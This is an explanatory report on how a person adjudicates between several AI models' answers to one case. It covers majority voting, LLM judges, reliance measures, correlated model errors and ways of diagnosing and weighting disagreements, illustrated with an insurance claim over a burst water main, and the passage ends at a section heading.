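# Human adjudication of multiple AI outputs

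## What it means for a person to adjudicate several AI outputs

In human adjudication of multiple AI outputs, several AI models, or several runs of one model, answer the same question, and a person then decides which answer stands. Organisations use it for tasks such as labelling data and checking the quality of AI search tools. Most of the models are large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they can give reasons along with an answer.

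In this report, an output is one model's answer to a case, along with any reasons it gives. The panel is the set of models or runs that produced outputs for that case. The reviewer is the person who decides the case after considering the outputs, and the criterion is the written rule, definition or category that the reviewer applies. Adjudication is the reviewer's reasoned choice of one of the outputs, or of a different answer if none is right.

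Suppose a water main bursts under the street, and water runs down a driveway and fills the basement. The owner claims for the damage on a homeowner's insurance policy that excludes loss caused by "flood". The insurer asks three models whether the exclusion covers this water. Models A and B output "yes", which would leave the owner with nothing, and model C outputs "no". A claims handler then has to decide whether the exclusion applies.

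### Voting, model judges and sign-off

A majority vote would reject the claim two to one, without anyone reading the reasons. That is quick, but A and B may have made a shared error, which is a mistake that several models make on the same case for the same reason.

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) directly compares voting with adjudication, though among human experts. Three retina specialists graded photographs for diabetic eye disease, first independently and then in discussion until they agreed on every image. A majority vote of the independent grades missed 11.9% of the cases that the specialists eventually agreed were moderate or worse, a large gap given that the same people graded the same images. The figure measures how far the vote departed from the discussion. It does not show that the discussion was right, because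 the agreed grade was the reference standard.

Some procedures combine adjudication with voting. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people re-judged items on which a dataset's label and two LLMs' labels did not all agree. If the two people could not agree on an item, a majority of five labels decided it: the dataset's, the two models' and the two people's. On a yes-or-no item, the two people's votes then cancel out, so the majority of the other three labels determines the result.

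Another alternative is to have an additional model judge the outputs, which is known as LLM-as-a-judge. This scales well, but the judge model may reward different things than a person would. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compares a judge model's scores with human ratings of interpretations of interview excerpts. Where the scores differed most, the model had given high marks for correct format and literal match, while the human raters looked for some understanding of what the speaker meant. For one excerpt, the model gave full marks to an interpretation that treated the speaker's acknowledgement of a change of topic as a substantive point.

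Sign-off differs from adjudication in that a person receives only one output and accepts or rejects it. This person is the usual "human in the loop", whom Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) define in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* as a decision-maker with discretionary power to override the AI's recommendation. A claims handler who received only model A's output would have that power but might never learn that another model had reached the opposite answer. *Who Determines What Is Relevant?*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM on judging search results, lists accepting or rejecting one LLM decision separately from choosing the best of several.

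Adjudication in the full sense requires the reviewer to have final authority over both the case and the meaning of the criterion, including the authority to reject every model's output. The claims handler may conclude that C's answer is right but its reasoning is bad, or that all three outputs misinterpret the policy.

### Questions of fact and questions of interpretation

Where the water came from is a question of fact. The reviewer could settle it by checking the water company's repair log, and an output that attributed the water to a river would be wrong whatever the policy meant. Whether "flood" includes water from a broken pipe is a question of interpretation that records of the event can't settle. The reviewer has to choose a reading of the criterion and defend it using the policy's definitions, ordinary usage and the rules for interpreting unclear exclusions.

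The New Jersey Appellate Division decided almost exactly this case in *Sosa v. Massachusetts Bay Insurance Company* (2019). The parties did not dispute that a water main had broken under a street, that about a foot of water had filled the lower floor of a house, or that the repair invoices exceeded $75,000. They disagreed only about what the policy's exclusion meant. The trial judge found the wording plain and ruled for the insurer. The appeal judges read the same wording and reversed. A notice in the policy defined flood as a "general" condition, which they took to mean one affecting a wide area. They also reasoned that a flood, in common usage, is the overflow of a body of water, and that a water main is not a body of water. Finally, they followed the rule that courts read exclusions narrowly and resolve ambiguity in the policyholder's favour.

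Other courts have disagreed about whether water from a broken main is a flood. PropertyCasualty360's *Insurance coverage Q and A of the week* (2026) describes a ruling under Alabama law that an ordinary buyer of insurance would not call such water "flood". That court thought the terms unambiguous, whereas the New Jersey judges had reached a similar result after finding one of them, "surface water", ambiguous. According to CMS's *Construction Insurance* (2007), the English High Court held that there had been a flood when a coupling failed on a water main at the Tate Gallery. The judge called the matter "a question of degree" and weighed six considerations, including the quantity of water and whether its arrival was abnormal. Flood was an insured risk in that contract, so a broad reading extended the cover rather than reducing it.

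The wording of the criterion can also change the answer. Barclay Damon's *New York Court of Appeals Holds Water Damage Exclusion Applicable* (2015) concerns an exclusion for water on or below the surface of the ground "regardless of its source". New York's highest court applied it to a burst main.

These rulings also show that the reading determines which facts are worth checking. Under the New Jersey reading, the claims handler needs to know how far the water spread, and under the English test, how much water there was. Under the New York wording, the source of the water hardly matters, though it seemed the obvious thing to establish.

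The eye specialists faced both kinds of question. Sometimes they disagreed about whether a dark spot was a lesion or dust on the lens. At other times they disagreed because the grading scale did not draw a clear boundary between "moderate" and "severe". Krause and colleagues report that many disputes disappeared once the three specialists had settled on more precise definitions.

There is some evidence that panels behave differently on numerical items than on interpretive ones. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study using Indian financial regulations, one person decided 174 items on which two judge models, Gemini and phi4-mini, had disagreed. The person sided with Gemini on 44 of 68 numerical items, but sided with each model about equally often (30 to 29) on items of regulatory interpretation. This evidence is suggestive at most, because it comes from a single adjudicator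 and only 59 interpretive items.

A model can state a reading in the same tone as a fact, which makes the two easy to confuse. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses an American judge, Newsom, who consulted an LLM about the ordinary meaning of a disputed legal term. The paper objects that such an answer builds in one view of what the term should cover, presents it as an empirical finding and pushes aside the rival readings at the centre of the dispute. A panel gives some protection, since C's "no" at least shows the claims handler that a rival reading exists, but a unanimous panel would give no such warning.

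### The steps of the process

1. A team, or a rule it has set, selects the cases that go to the reviewer. It may send every case, or only those on which the outputs differ plus a sample of the rest.
2. The reviewer studies the case and the criterion without the outputs, forms a view and writes it down. The claims handler reads the policy and the repair log and notes "probably not a flood".
3. The reviewer sees the outputs, with or without the models' names, their reasons and the vote count.
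4. The reviewer weighs them, looking for the crux: the single disputed fact, step or reading on which the disagreement turns. Here it is whether a flood must come from a body of water.
5. The reviewer records the decision, the reading of the criterion behind it and the reasons, so that the next burst main gets the same treatment.
6. The team checks the process, for instance by comparing decisions with known answers or by giving a second reviewer some of the same cases.

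Working systems tend to carry out only some of these steps. In *A Case Study of Scalable Content Annotation* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), three LLMs labelled snippets of computer code, and a person reviewed a snippet when the models disagreed or showed low confidence. On the hardest task, which required inventing new categories, people reviewed 67.2% of the snippets. Accuracy was 96.0% on those and 83.6% on the snippets that no person reviewed. The reviewers worked from the models' labels and reasoning, and the paper describes no step in which reviewers labelled a snippet before seeing the models' output.

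The scientific publisher Elsevier uses a similar arrangement to rate the answers of its AI search tools. Two models score each answer from 1 to 5, a subject expert decides where the models disagree, and people spot-check the scores where the models agree (Roche, 2025, *LLMs as a Jury*). The company reports that this cut the experts' workload on search evaluations by more than 80%.

### Overreliance, under-reliance and discrimination

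Overreliance is accepting an AI answer that is wrong. Fluency, meaning how easy a text is to read and understand regardless of its truth, can encourage it. Under-reliance is rejecting an AI answer that is right. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports under-reliance in a logical-reasoning experiment with 249 people, where participants who overestimated their own performance used the AI's advice less.

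A reviewer can easily avoid under-reliance alone by accepting every output, or over-reliance alone by rejecting every output. Adjudication requires discrimination, the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, which is distinct from a general readiness to accept them.

The two standard measures come from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023). Both require the reviewer's first answer, the AI's answer, the reviewer's final answer and a reference label (the answer treated as correct).

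- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the reviewer began wrong, the AI was right and the reviewer switched to the AI's answer ÷ all cases in which the reviewer began wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the reviewer began right, the AI was wrong and the reviewer held firm ÷ all cases in which the reviewer began right and the AI was wrong.

Both exclude cases in which the reviewer's first answer already matched the AI's, because nobody can tell whom the reviewer relied on in those cases.

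Suppose a reviewer decides 100 yes-or-no cases. The reviewer's first answer is right in 60 and the AI's in 70. Both are right in 40 cases and both are wrong in 10. Only the AI is right in 30, and only the reviewer is right in 20. If the reviewer changes nothing when the two agree, the reviewer's final accuracy depends on how they resolve the 50 disagreements.

| Reviewer's behaviour | Switches when the AI is right | Holds firm when the AI is wrong | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy |
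|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 15 of 30 | 10 of 20 | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| Accepts more | 24 of 30 | 4 of 20 | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| Discriminates better | 24 of 30 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The reviewer who simply accepts more of the AI's answers switches to them in 80% of disagreements, whether the AI is right or wrong, and so isn't distinguishing good answers from bad ones. Accuracy still rises by three points, because the AI is right in more of the disagreements than the reviewer is. But the reviewer also abandons 16 correct first answers for wrong ones, up from 10. A manager who tracked only accuracy would count this as an improvement in reviewing.

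Schoeffer and colleagues prove the general point for reviewers who see the AI's answer straight away. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy on yes-or-no questions and *a* the share of its answers that the reviewer accepts. The reviewer is right when they accept a correct answer or reject a wrong one, so if they cannot tell the two apart, their expected accuracy is *ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*). With an AI that is right 70% of the time, that comes to 50% if the reviewer accepts half its answers, 58% if they accept 70%, and 70% if they accept all of them. Accuracy rises with acceptance but never exceeds the AI's own, so on this measure the reviewer adds nothing.

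In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%), and the explanations' effect on acceptance did not measurably depend on whether the advice was right. Schemmer and colleagues got a more hopeful result when 199 people sorted fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. Highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict raised RAIR from about 30% to 39%, a change of borderline statistical significance. RSR fell from 72% to 69%, which could easily be due to chance.

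RAIR and RSR were designed for a single adviser and fit a panel less well. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with panels of up to five AI advisers, treats the majority's recommendation as the AI's answer. Suppose the claims handler first thinks the burst main is a flood, then reads model C's dissent and rightly changes to "no". Neither measure counts this case because the handler's first answer matched the majority, even though a panel is meant to help people correct such mistakes.

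The need for a reference label is a more basic limit. The repair log provides one for the source of the water. The meaning of "flood" has no label until someone with authority settles how to read the word, and in *Sosa* that reading was reversed on appeal.

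## How much agreement between models should count

When a case has no reference label, agreement between models is often the first evidence a reviewer has. The classical argument for trusting it is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that voters on a yes-or-no question are equally accurate, that each is right more than half the time, and that their errors are independent, so one voter's error on a case gives no clue to whether another has erred. Under these assumptions, a majority is more reliable than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. Three independent models that are each 80% accurate produce a correct majority 89.6% of the time, and nine do so 98.0% of the time.

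The theorem also implies that if each voter is right less than half the time, a larger group makes the majority less likely to be right. So adding models to a panel that is accurate overall can make it less accurate on the cases that most of them get wrong.

### Three models that agree

Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally likely before anyone sees the outputs, that each of three models is 80% accurate whichever answer is true, and that all three output "yes". If their errors are independent, all three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases and all three are wrong in 0.2³ = 0.8%. In the remaining cases the models disagree, so the calculation excludes them. The chance that the unanimous answer is right is 0.512 ÷ (0.512 + 0.008), or about 98.5%.

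Now suppose that in 40% of cases the three models all give one shared answer, which is right 80% of the time. In the other 60%, their errors are independent, as before.

- All three right: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.512 = 0.6272
- All three wrong: 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.008 = 0.0848

The unanimous answer is now right with probability 0.6272 ÷ 0.7120, or 88.1%. Each model is as accurate as before, but a unanimous answer is wrong nearly eight times as often. The odds that it is right have dropped from 64:1 to about 7:1, which is lower than the 16:1 that agreement between two independent models would give.

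A bigger panel doesn't help here. When nine such models agree, they are right only 83% of the time. Nine models answering independently rarely all agree, so most unanimous answers come from cases where the models did not answer independently.

Both figures also assume that "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. If only one case in ten is truly a "yes", a "yes" from all three outputs is right 88% of the time with independent errors and 45% of the time with the shared answers.

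### The effective number of votes

Error correlation, written φ, measures this overlap. In the example, each model is wrong in 20% of cases, so two independent models would both be wrong in 4%. With the shared answers, both are wrong in 10.4%, which gives φ = 0.4.

The statistician Leslie Kish devised a formula for survey samples whose members resemble one another, and it applies to panels too. If *k* votes each have variance *v* and every pair has correlation φ, their average has variance *v*(1 + (*k* − 1)φ) ÷ *k*. The average of *n* independent votes has variance *v* ÷ *n*. Setting the two equal gives:

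effective number of votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Three models with φ = 0.4 count as 1.67 effective votes. As *k* grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, so no number of models at that correlation can count as more than 2.5. The effective count is a guide to how much information a panel holds, but it doesn't give the equivalent number of independent votes for every purpose. By the odds above, for example, the unanimous panel of three is equivalent to only about 1.4 independent votes.

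### Nine judges from seven families

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label served as the correct answer.

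The nine models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which made their votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The first five models alone gave the equivalent of 1.96. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair.

The nine models gave the same label on 319 pairs, and that label was right 90.9% of the time. This is one error in eleven, compared with roughly one in 5,000 if the models had been independent. On the other 681 pairs, the majority label was right 63.1% of the time.

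Kohli repeated the test on three more datasets and simulated how the same judges would have done if their errors had been independent.

| Task | Majority of nine | Best single model | Simulated independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
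| Choosing the better chatbot answer (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

More complex ways of combining the votes recovered little of the shortfall. Kohli tried weighting each model by its measured accuracy, and also tried Dawid–Skene, which infers each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the actual majority and the simulated one. Weights based on the correlations themselves closed 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI. On RewardBench, dropping any one of six judges raised the panel's accuracy.

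The comparison with the best single model has two caveats. A team needs labelled test cases to identify that model, and the "correct" label is decided by a popular vote among people, so some of the models' errors may be defensible minority readings. But ambiguity does not explain much of the correlation, since the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

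### Other tasks and newer models

The same pattern appears in much larger collections of models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard the average was 60%, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on another it was 42%, against 13% by chance. More accurate models picked the same wrong option more often, even after allowing for shared companies and architectures. Most of the models were from 2024 or earlier.

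A more recent panel of models gave a similar result on legal questions. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 four-option questions to 15 models, the oldest from 2024 and the newest including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below Gemini's 90.5%. The vote still did better than 11 of the 15 models, the lowest of which scored 57.7%.

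*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation, but the figure needs some discounting because of how the study measures error. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events and found that their errors correlated at 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, coded as 0 or 1, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two forecasters who picked unrelated numbers near 50% would therefore have highly correlated errors on questions split evenly between "yes" and "no" outcomes, even if they shared no bias. All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a common fault.

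Newer models show no sign of making more independent errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested models current in June 2026. Among 15 of them, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1, errors correlated at 0.46 on a mix of easier benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder one. Correlations in Kohli's older panel ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 across four datasets. The tasks differ, so this comparison can't establish a trend, and models released since June could behave differently.

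Chen also found that pairwise correlations can understate how often all models fail together. Sixty-seven models, including GPT-5.5, all failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Chen's explanation, which resembles the 40% example, is that something makes every model fail together on a small share of questions, where adding models doesn't help. Two panels with identical pairwise correlations can differ in how often all their members fail, so a team that wants to know this rate has to count joint failures directly.

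### Why models make the same mistakes

Some cases are hard for everyone. Kohli tested this by adjusting for how much the human annotators disagreed on each item. That disagreement accounted for 7% to 14% of the shortfall on the first dataset and at most about a third on the others. Mistakes in the answer key would also look like shared errors, since the key would mark every correct model wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this with 15 small models making rough numerical estimates. Its audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as doubtful, and removing those items changed the models' average common error by only about 5%.

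The usual explanation for agreement between models is common training. Spiro suggests that overlapping web data, similar fine-tuning on human feedback and a similar architecture contribute, but does not separate their effects. Kim and colleagues separate some of these effects. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement on errors, and sharing a base architecture with 7.6 points more.

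Brand names don't reliably indicate which models are related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Even unrelated models can make the same errors when they are given the same inputs. Two of the hardest Colombian questions concerned a resolution that the prompt did not include. All 15 models failed one of them, and all but one failed the other. Similarly, if the claims handler gave all three models an outdated copy of the policy, or a search result that misquotes it, they might well agree on what that text says and still be wrong about the policy.

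The wording of a prompt can also shift answers in one direction. In the numerical-estimation study, some models' runs used different versions of the prompt. For one model, errors within a run correlated at up to 0.65, and the correlation nearly disappeared once the analysis removed the shift common to each run.

### Which kinds of diversity help

Using several models is better than asking one model several times. Chen compared repeated samples from the best single model with a panel of different models of similar accuracy. Errors correlated at 0.80 between the repeated samples and at 0.42 between the different models. With three votes each, the mixed panel was more accurate by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

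*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) shows that agreement between repeated runs of a model can be misleading. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its 50 samples on 77% of entries. Those consistent answers were wrong 48% of the time. Part of the consistency came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content for only 56% of them. Shuffling options is therefore an easy way to expose some false agreement.

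Choosing models from different families usually lowers the correlation, but the size of the drop varies a good deal. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, found one of the larger drops, across 21 combinations of model and prompt. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a moderate drop among 15 open-weight models judging whether statements were true. The researchers read the verdicts with probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. The numerical-estimation study found no clear difference between families.

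| What changes | Error correlation before | Error correlation after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models instead of samples from one | 0.80 | 0.42 | Chen |
| Different family | 0.53 | 0.34 | *SynthAVE* |
| Different family | 0.36 | 0.26 | Gorbett and colleagues |
| Different family | 0.53 | 0.46 | Chen |
| Different family | 0.44 | 0.39 | Kohli |
| Reworded prompt for the whole panel | 0.39 | 0.39 | Kohli |
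| Step-by-step reasoning for the whole panel | 0.39 | 0.46 | Kohli |

Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most correlated. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, since the best models tended to fail on the same hard items. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the outputs are, made no difference either.

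Lower correlation is also worth less than it sounds. Gorbett and colleagues give the rate at which two models accept the same false claim, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' error rates on false claims:

false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + φ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of φ = 0.4, they both accept 10.4% of false claims. Halving the correlation reduces this to 7.2%, while halving both error rates reduces it to 4.6%. In the study, pairing models across families reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of probe and raised it slightly with another. When a good model is replaced with a weaker one from another company, the extra errors can easily outweigh the benefit of lower correlation.

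A more promising approach is to choose panel members by measuring which models fail together. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two that duplicated the others with individually weaker models, ranked 15th or lower out of 32. The panels became more varied, and their accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. This small gain depends on having labelled cases. Size alone achieved little, since all 32 models together carried only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes.

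A team that measures its own panel could use the statistic in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). It measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, among the questions that at least one of them gets wrong. This is how often a second model would fail to expose the first one's mistake. For the three-model example, the figure is 35%, compared with 11% if the errors were independent.

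### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no reference labels. It pairs each statement with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both statements has contradicted itself, and two models that accept both certainly share an error. The claims handler could ask the panel separately whether the exclusion covers the water and whether the water falls outside the exclusion.

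The check catches only contradictions. If two models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, their outputs look the same as correct agreement. With a correction for the models' tendency to answer "yes", the check caught between 30% and 78% of the models' shared errors, depending on the dataset.

The same team trained a detector to rank the claims that two models had both accepted by how likely they were to be false. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored 0.82 on the kind of data it had trained on and about 0.64 on unfamiliar datasets, with some of those below chance. A simpler score, based on how close the less confident probe came to changing its verdict, did better on unfamiliar data and needed no labels beyond those used to train the probes. A reviewer could use such a ranking to choose which agreed cases to check first, but low-ranked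 claims could still be false.

### What agreement is still worth

Agreement between models is still evidence, and on some questions strong evidence. In Kohli's data, unanimous answers were right far more often than majority answers on split items. *SynthAVE*'s 21 judges amounted to only about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge.

The fullest defence is Liu's *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a different work from Roche's of the same name. Four models from different families each solved a problem once, and their most common answer determined which of 12 candidate solutions, all from one model, to accept. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, this method selected a correct solution 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for taking the most common answer among the 12 candidates.

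Liu's explanation is that a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so models that err tend to give different answers. In the simplest version of the mathematical model, the chance that all *M* models agree on the same wrong answer is the chance that all of them err, multiplied by *s*^*M*, where *s* is the chance that an erring model gives the most likely wrong answer. On a yes-or-no question *s* is 1, because there is only one wrong answer. When three independent models with 80% accuracy agree, they are right 98.5% of the time if *s* is 1 and 99.8% of the time if *s* is 0.5. Agreement on an exact figure should therefore count for more than agreement on "yes".

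The measured rates fit this. The four models never all gave the same wrong answer on the 60 problems from two years of the competition. They did so on 4% of olympiad problems, 3% of GPQA questions and 14% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test with up to ten options. The GPQA figure may be unreliable, because the panel's consensus was right on only 37% of the questions, while the best single model in Chen's study scored 85% on its share of the same test.

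Open questions do not make models more accurate. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 GPQA questions, the number that every model got wrong rose from zero to ten. But if the models give different wrong answers, the reviewer sees a disagreement, which is at least a warning.

For questions with checkable answers, the most useful guide to how much agreement should count is how often unanimous answers were right on past cases of the same kind. Kohli's estimates of independence stabilized after about 200 labelled items, which many teams could manage. Without such a record, a reviewer has little reason to give agreement among nine models much more weight than agreement between two.

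Questions of interpretation are harder, because several models may share a reading that the people responsible for the criterion would reject. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified why students had gone wrong in 100 mathematics tutoring dialogues. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models agreed with one another at 0.76 to 0.78, which would count as reliable labelling by the usual standards, but they agreed with the human consensus at only 0.52 to 0.60.

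A large panel of models is also not a good substitute for asking people how they understand a phrase. Li and colleagues compared the spread of answers from 32 models with the spread among people who annotated the same sentences. The models estimated the human split about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would. Three models that all output "yes" to the flood question may therefore be a poor guide even to ordinary usage. Their agreement is even less useful on the points that decided *Sosa* (a definition elsewhere in the policy and the rule that ambiguity favours the policyholder), unless the models' reasons address those points.

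## How to read and weigh a disagreement

When models on a panel disagree, either at least one output is wrong or the question has more than one acceptable answer. The vote count can't show which, so the reviewer needs to find out why the models differ before deciding which model to believe. *Doc2CI* (2026), a study of models that write configuration files for software projects, examined inputs on which one model scored almost perfectly and others scored near zero. The remedy would be to sample several models if they had interpreted the task in different but defensible ways, to pick a better model if only some could do the task, or to fix the reference answer if it was wrong.

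### Five causes and their tests

| Cause of the split | Test | Result that points to this cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Run each model again several times | One model gives both answers | Give that model's vote little weight |
| Different information | Compare the models' sources, then give every model the same ones | The split disappears | Decide which sources apply to the case |
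| Factual error | Check the disputed claim against a record | The record contradicts an output | Disregard any conclusion that depends on the claim |
| Ambiguous criterion | Restate the criterion with each possible meaning and rerun | The models agree under each meaning | Choose a meaning and record it |
| More than one defensible reading | Ask what would change each answer | The models accept the same facts and wording but weigh them differently | Decide, and record the reasons and the rival reading |

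The tests matter because it is hard to tell the cause of a disagreement from reading alone. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), native speakers of eleven languages and the study's standard grader agreed almost perfectly on whether models' answers were right (0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but barely more than chance (0.09) on whether a wrong answer showed a particular kind of reasoning failure. Surface features of a case don't help much either. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had seven models score transcripts of company calls on thirteen qualities. Factors including the company's characteristics, the text's features and the similarity of the models' justifications explained only 20% of the variation in how much the models disagreed.

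Rerunning the models is the easiest test. Suppose the claims handler runs each model ten times on the burst main claim. Model A outputs "yes" every time, C outputs "no" every time, and B outputs "yes" six times and "no" four times. Because B is split almost evenly, the original two-to-one vote was closer to a one-to-one tie. Fewer runs could miss this variation, since a model that outputs "yes" 70% of the time will do so five times in a row about 17% of the time. A stable answer can also be wrong, as Ding's repeated samples from GPT-4.1 showed.

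Next, the handler compares what each model was given. Perhaps C received the whole policy, including the notice that defines flood as a "general" condition, and A received only the exclusion. Human reviewers can also be working from incomplete text. In two of the disputes that *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* examined, the human had marked an answer as missing because the review copy cut the text off at about 4,000 characters.

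If the sources themselves conflict, the handler should ask how. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) sorts such conflicts into four kinds, which might look like this in the flood case:

- Timing: one record gives the time when the pipe broke and another the time of the repair.
- Scope or definition: a news report calls the street "flooded" in the everyday sense, and the policy defines the word more narrowly.
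- Measurement: one report gives the depth of water in the street and another the depth in the basement.
- Direct contradiction: two reports name different pipes.

Only a direct contradiction means that one of the sources must be wrong. The 32 models in the study fully recalled 39% of measurement conflicts but only 18% of timing conflicts and direct contradictions. Two models may therefore disagree because each recalled a different side of the same conflict.

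Checking for factual errors is simpler. If B's "yes" depends on a river that the repair log rules out, B's answer is unsupported, although "yes" could still be right for another reason.

The handler tests the criterion by rerunning the models with "flood" spelled out, first as "the overflow of a natural body of water" and then as "a large amount of water covering land that is usually dry". If every model outputs "no" under the first wording and "yes" under the second, the disagreement was over the meaning of "flood", not the facts. A split panel is good reason to suspect the criterion. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that 13 models disagreed with one another much more on texts that divided human coders. Small prompt changes also shifted most models' answers more on those texts.

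Sometimes the models still disagree after the handler has fixed the wording. Under the English test, which treats flood as a question of degree, two models could agree on the quantity of water and on how abnormal its arrival was, yet differ on whether it was a flood. Asking each model what would change its answer reveals this. Model A might change its answer if there had been less water, and Model C if there had been more. Hedged outputs are another hint that a case is close. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models chose the "uncertain" option more often on questions where three human annotators agreed less.

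### Weighting votes by accuracy

If the models had the same information and the criterion is clear, the reviewer may still face a factual dispute that no record settles. For yes-or-no questions, the log-odds rule gives each model's vote a weight based on the model's accuracy *p*:

weight = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

The side with the larger total weight wins. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) credits the rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other way of combining the votes has a lower chance of error. The result assumes that the accuracies are known, that errors are independent and that "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. A model that is right half the time gets no weight, and a vote from a model that is usually wrong counts for the other side.

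Suppose that models with 60% and 70% accuracy output "yes" and a model with 90% accuracy outputs "no". The weights for "yes" are 0.405 and 0.847, which total about 1.25, and the weight for "no" is 2.197. The difference of 0.94 corresponds to odds of 2.57 to 1, so the dissenter is right about 72% of the time and a majority vote would usually pick the wrong side. A direct count gives the same result. Only the dissenter is right in 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 10.8% of all cases, and only the dissenter is wrong in 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 4.2%, so the dissenter is right in 10.8 ÷ 15.0 = 72% of these disagreements.

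This conclusion depends on the 90% figure. The dissenter is the better bet only if its accuracy is above 77.8%, and a model that got 18 of 20 test cases right could plausibly have a true accuracy from 70% to 97%. A model with a perfect score on a few test cases would also get infinite weight. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, *p* − ½, which also favours the dissenter here, by 0.4 to 0.3, but relies less on a single very accurate model.

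A model's "yes" and "no" can also deserve different weights. Suppose a model outputs "yes" in 95% of cases where "yes" is true, but also in 50% of cases where "no" is true. Its "yes" multiplies the odds of "yes" by only 1.9 (0.95 ÷ 0.50), while its "no" multiplies the odds of "no" by 10 (0.50 ÷ 0.05). A reviewer should therefore take notice of a "no" from a model that nearly always outputs "yes".

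### What correlation does to the weights

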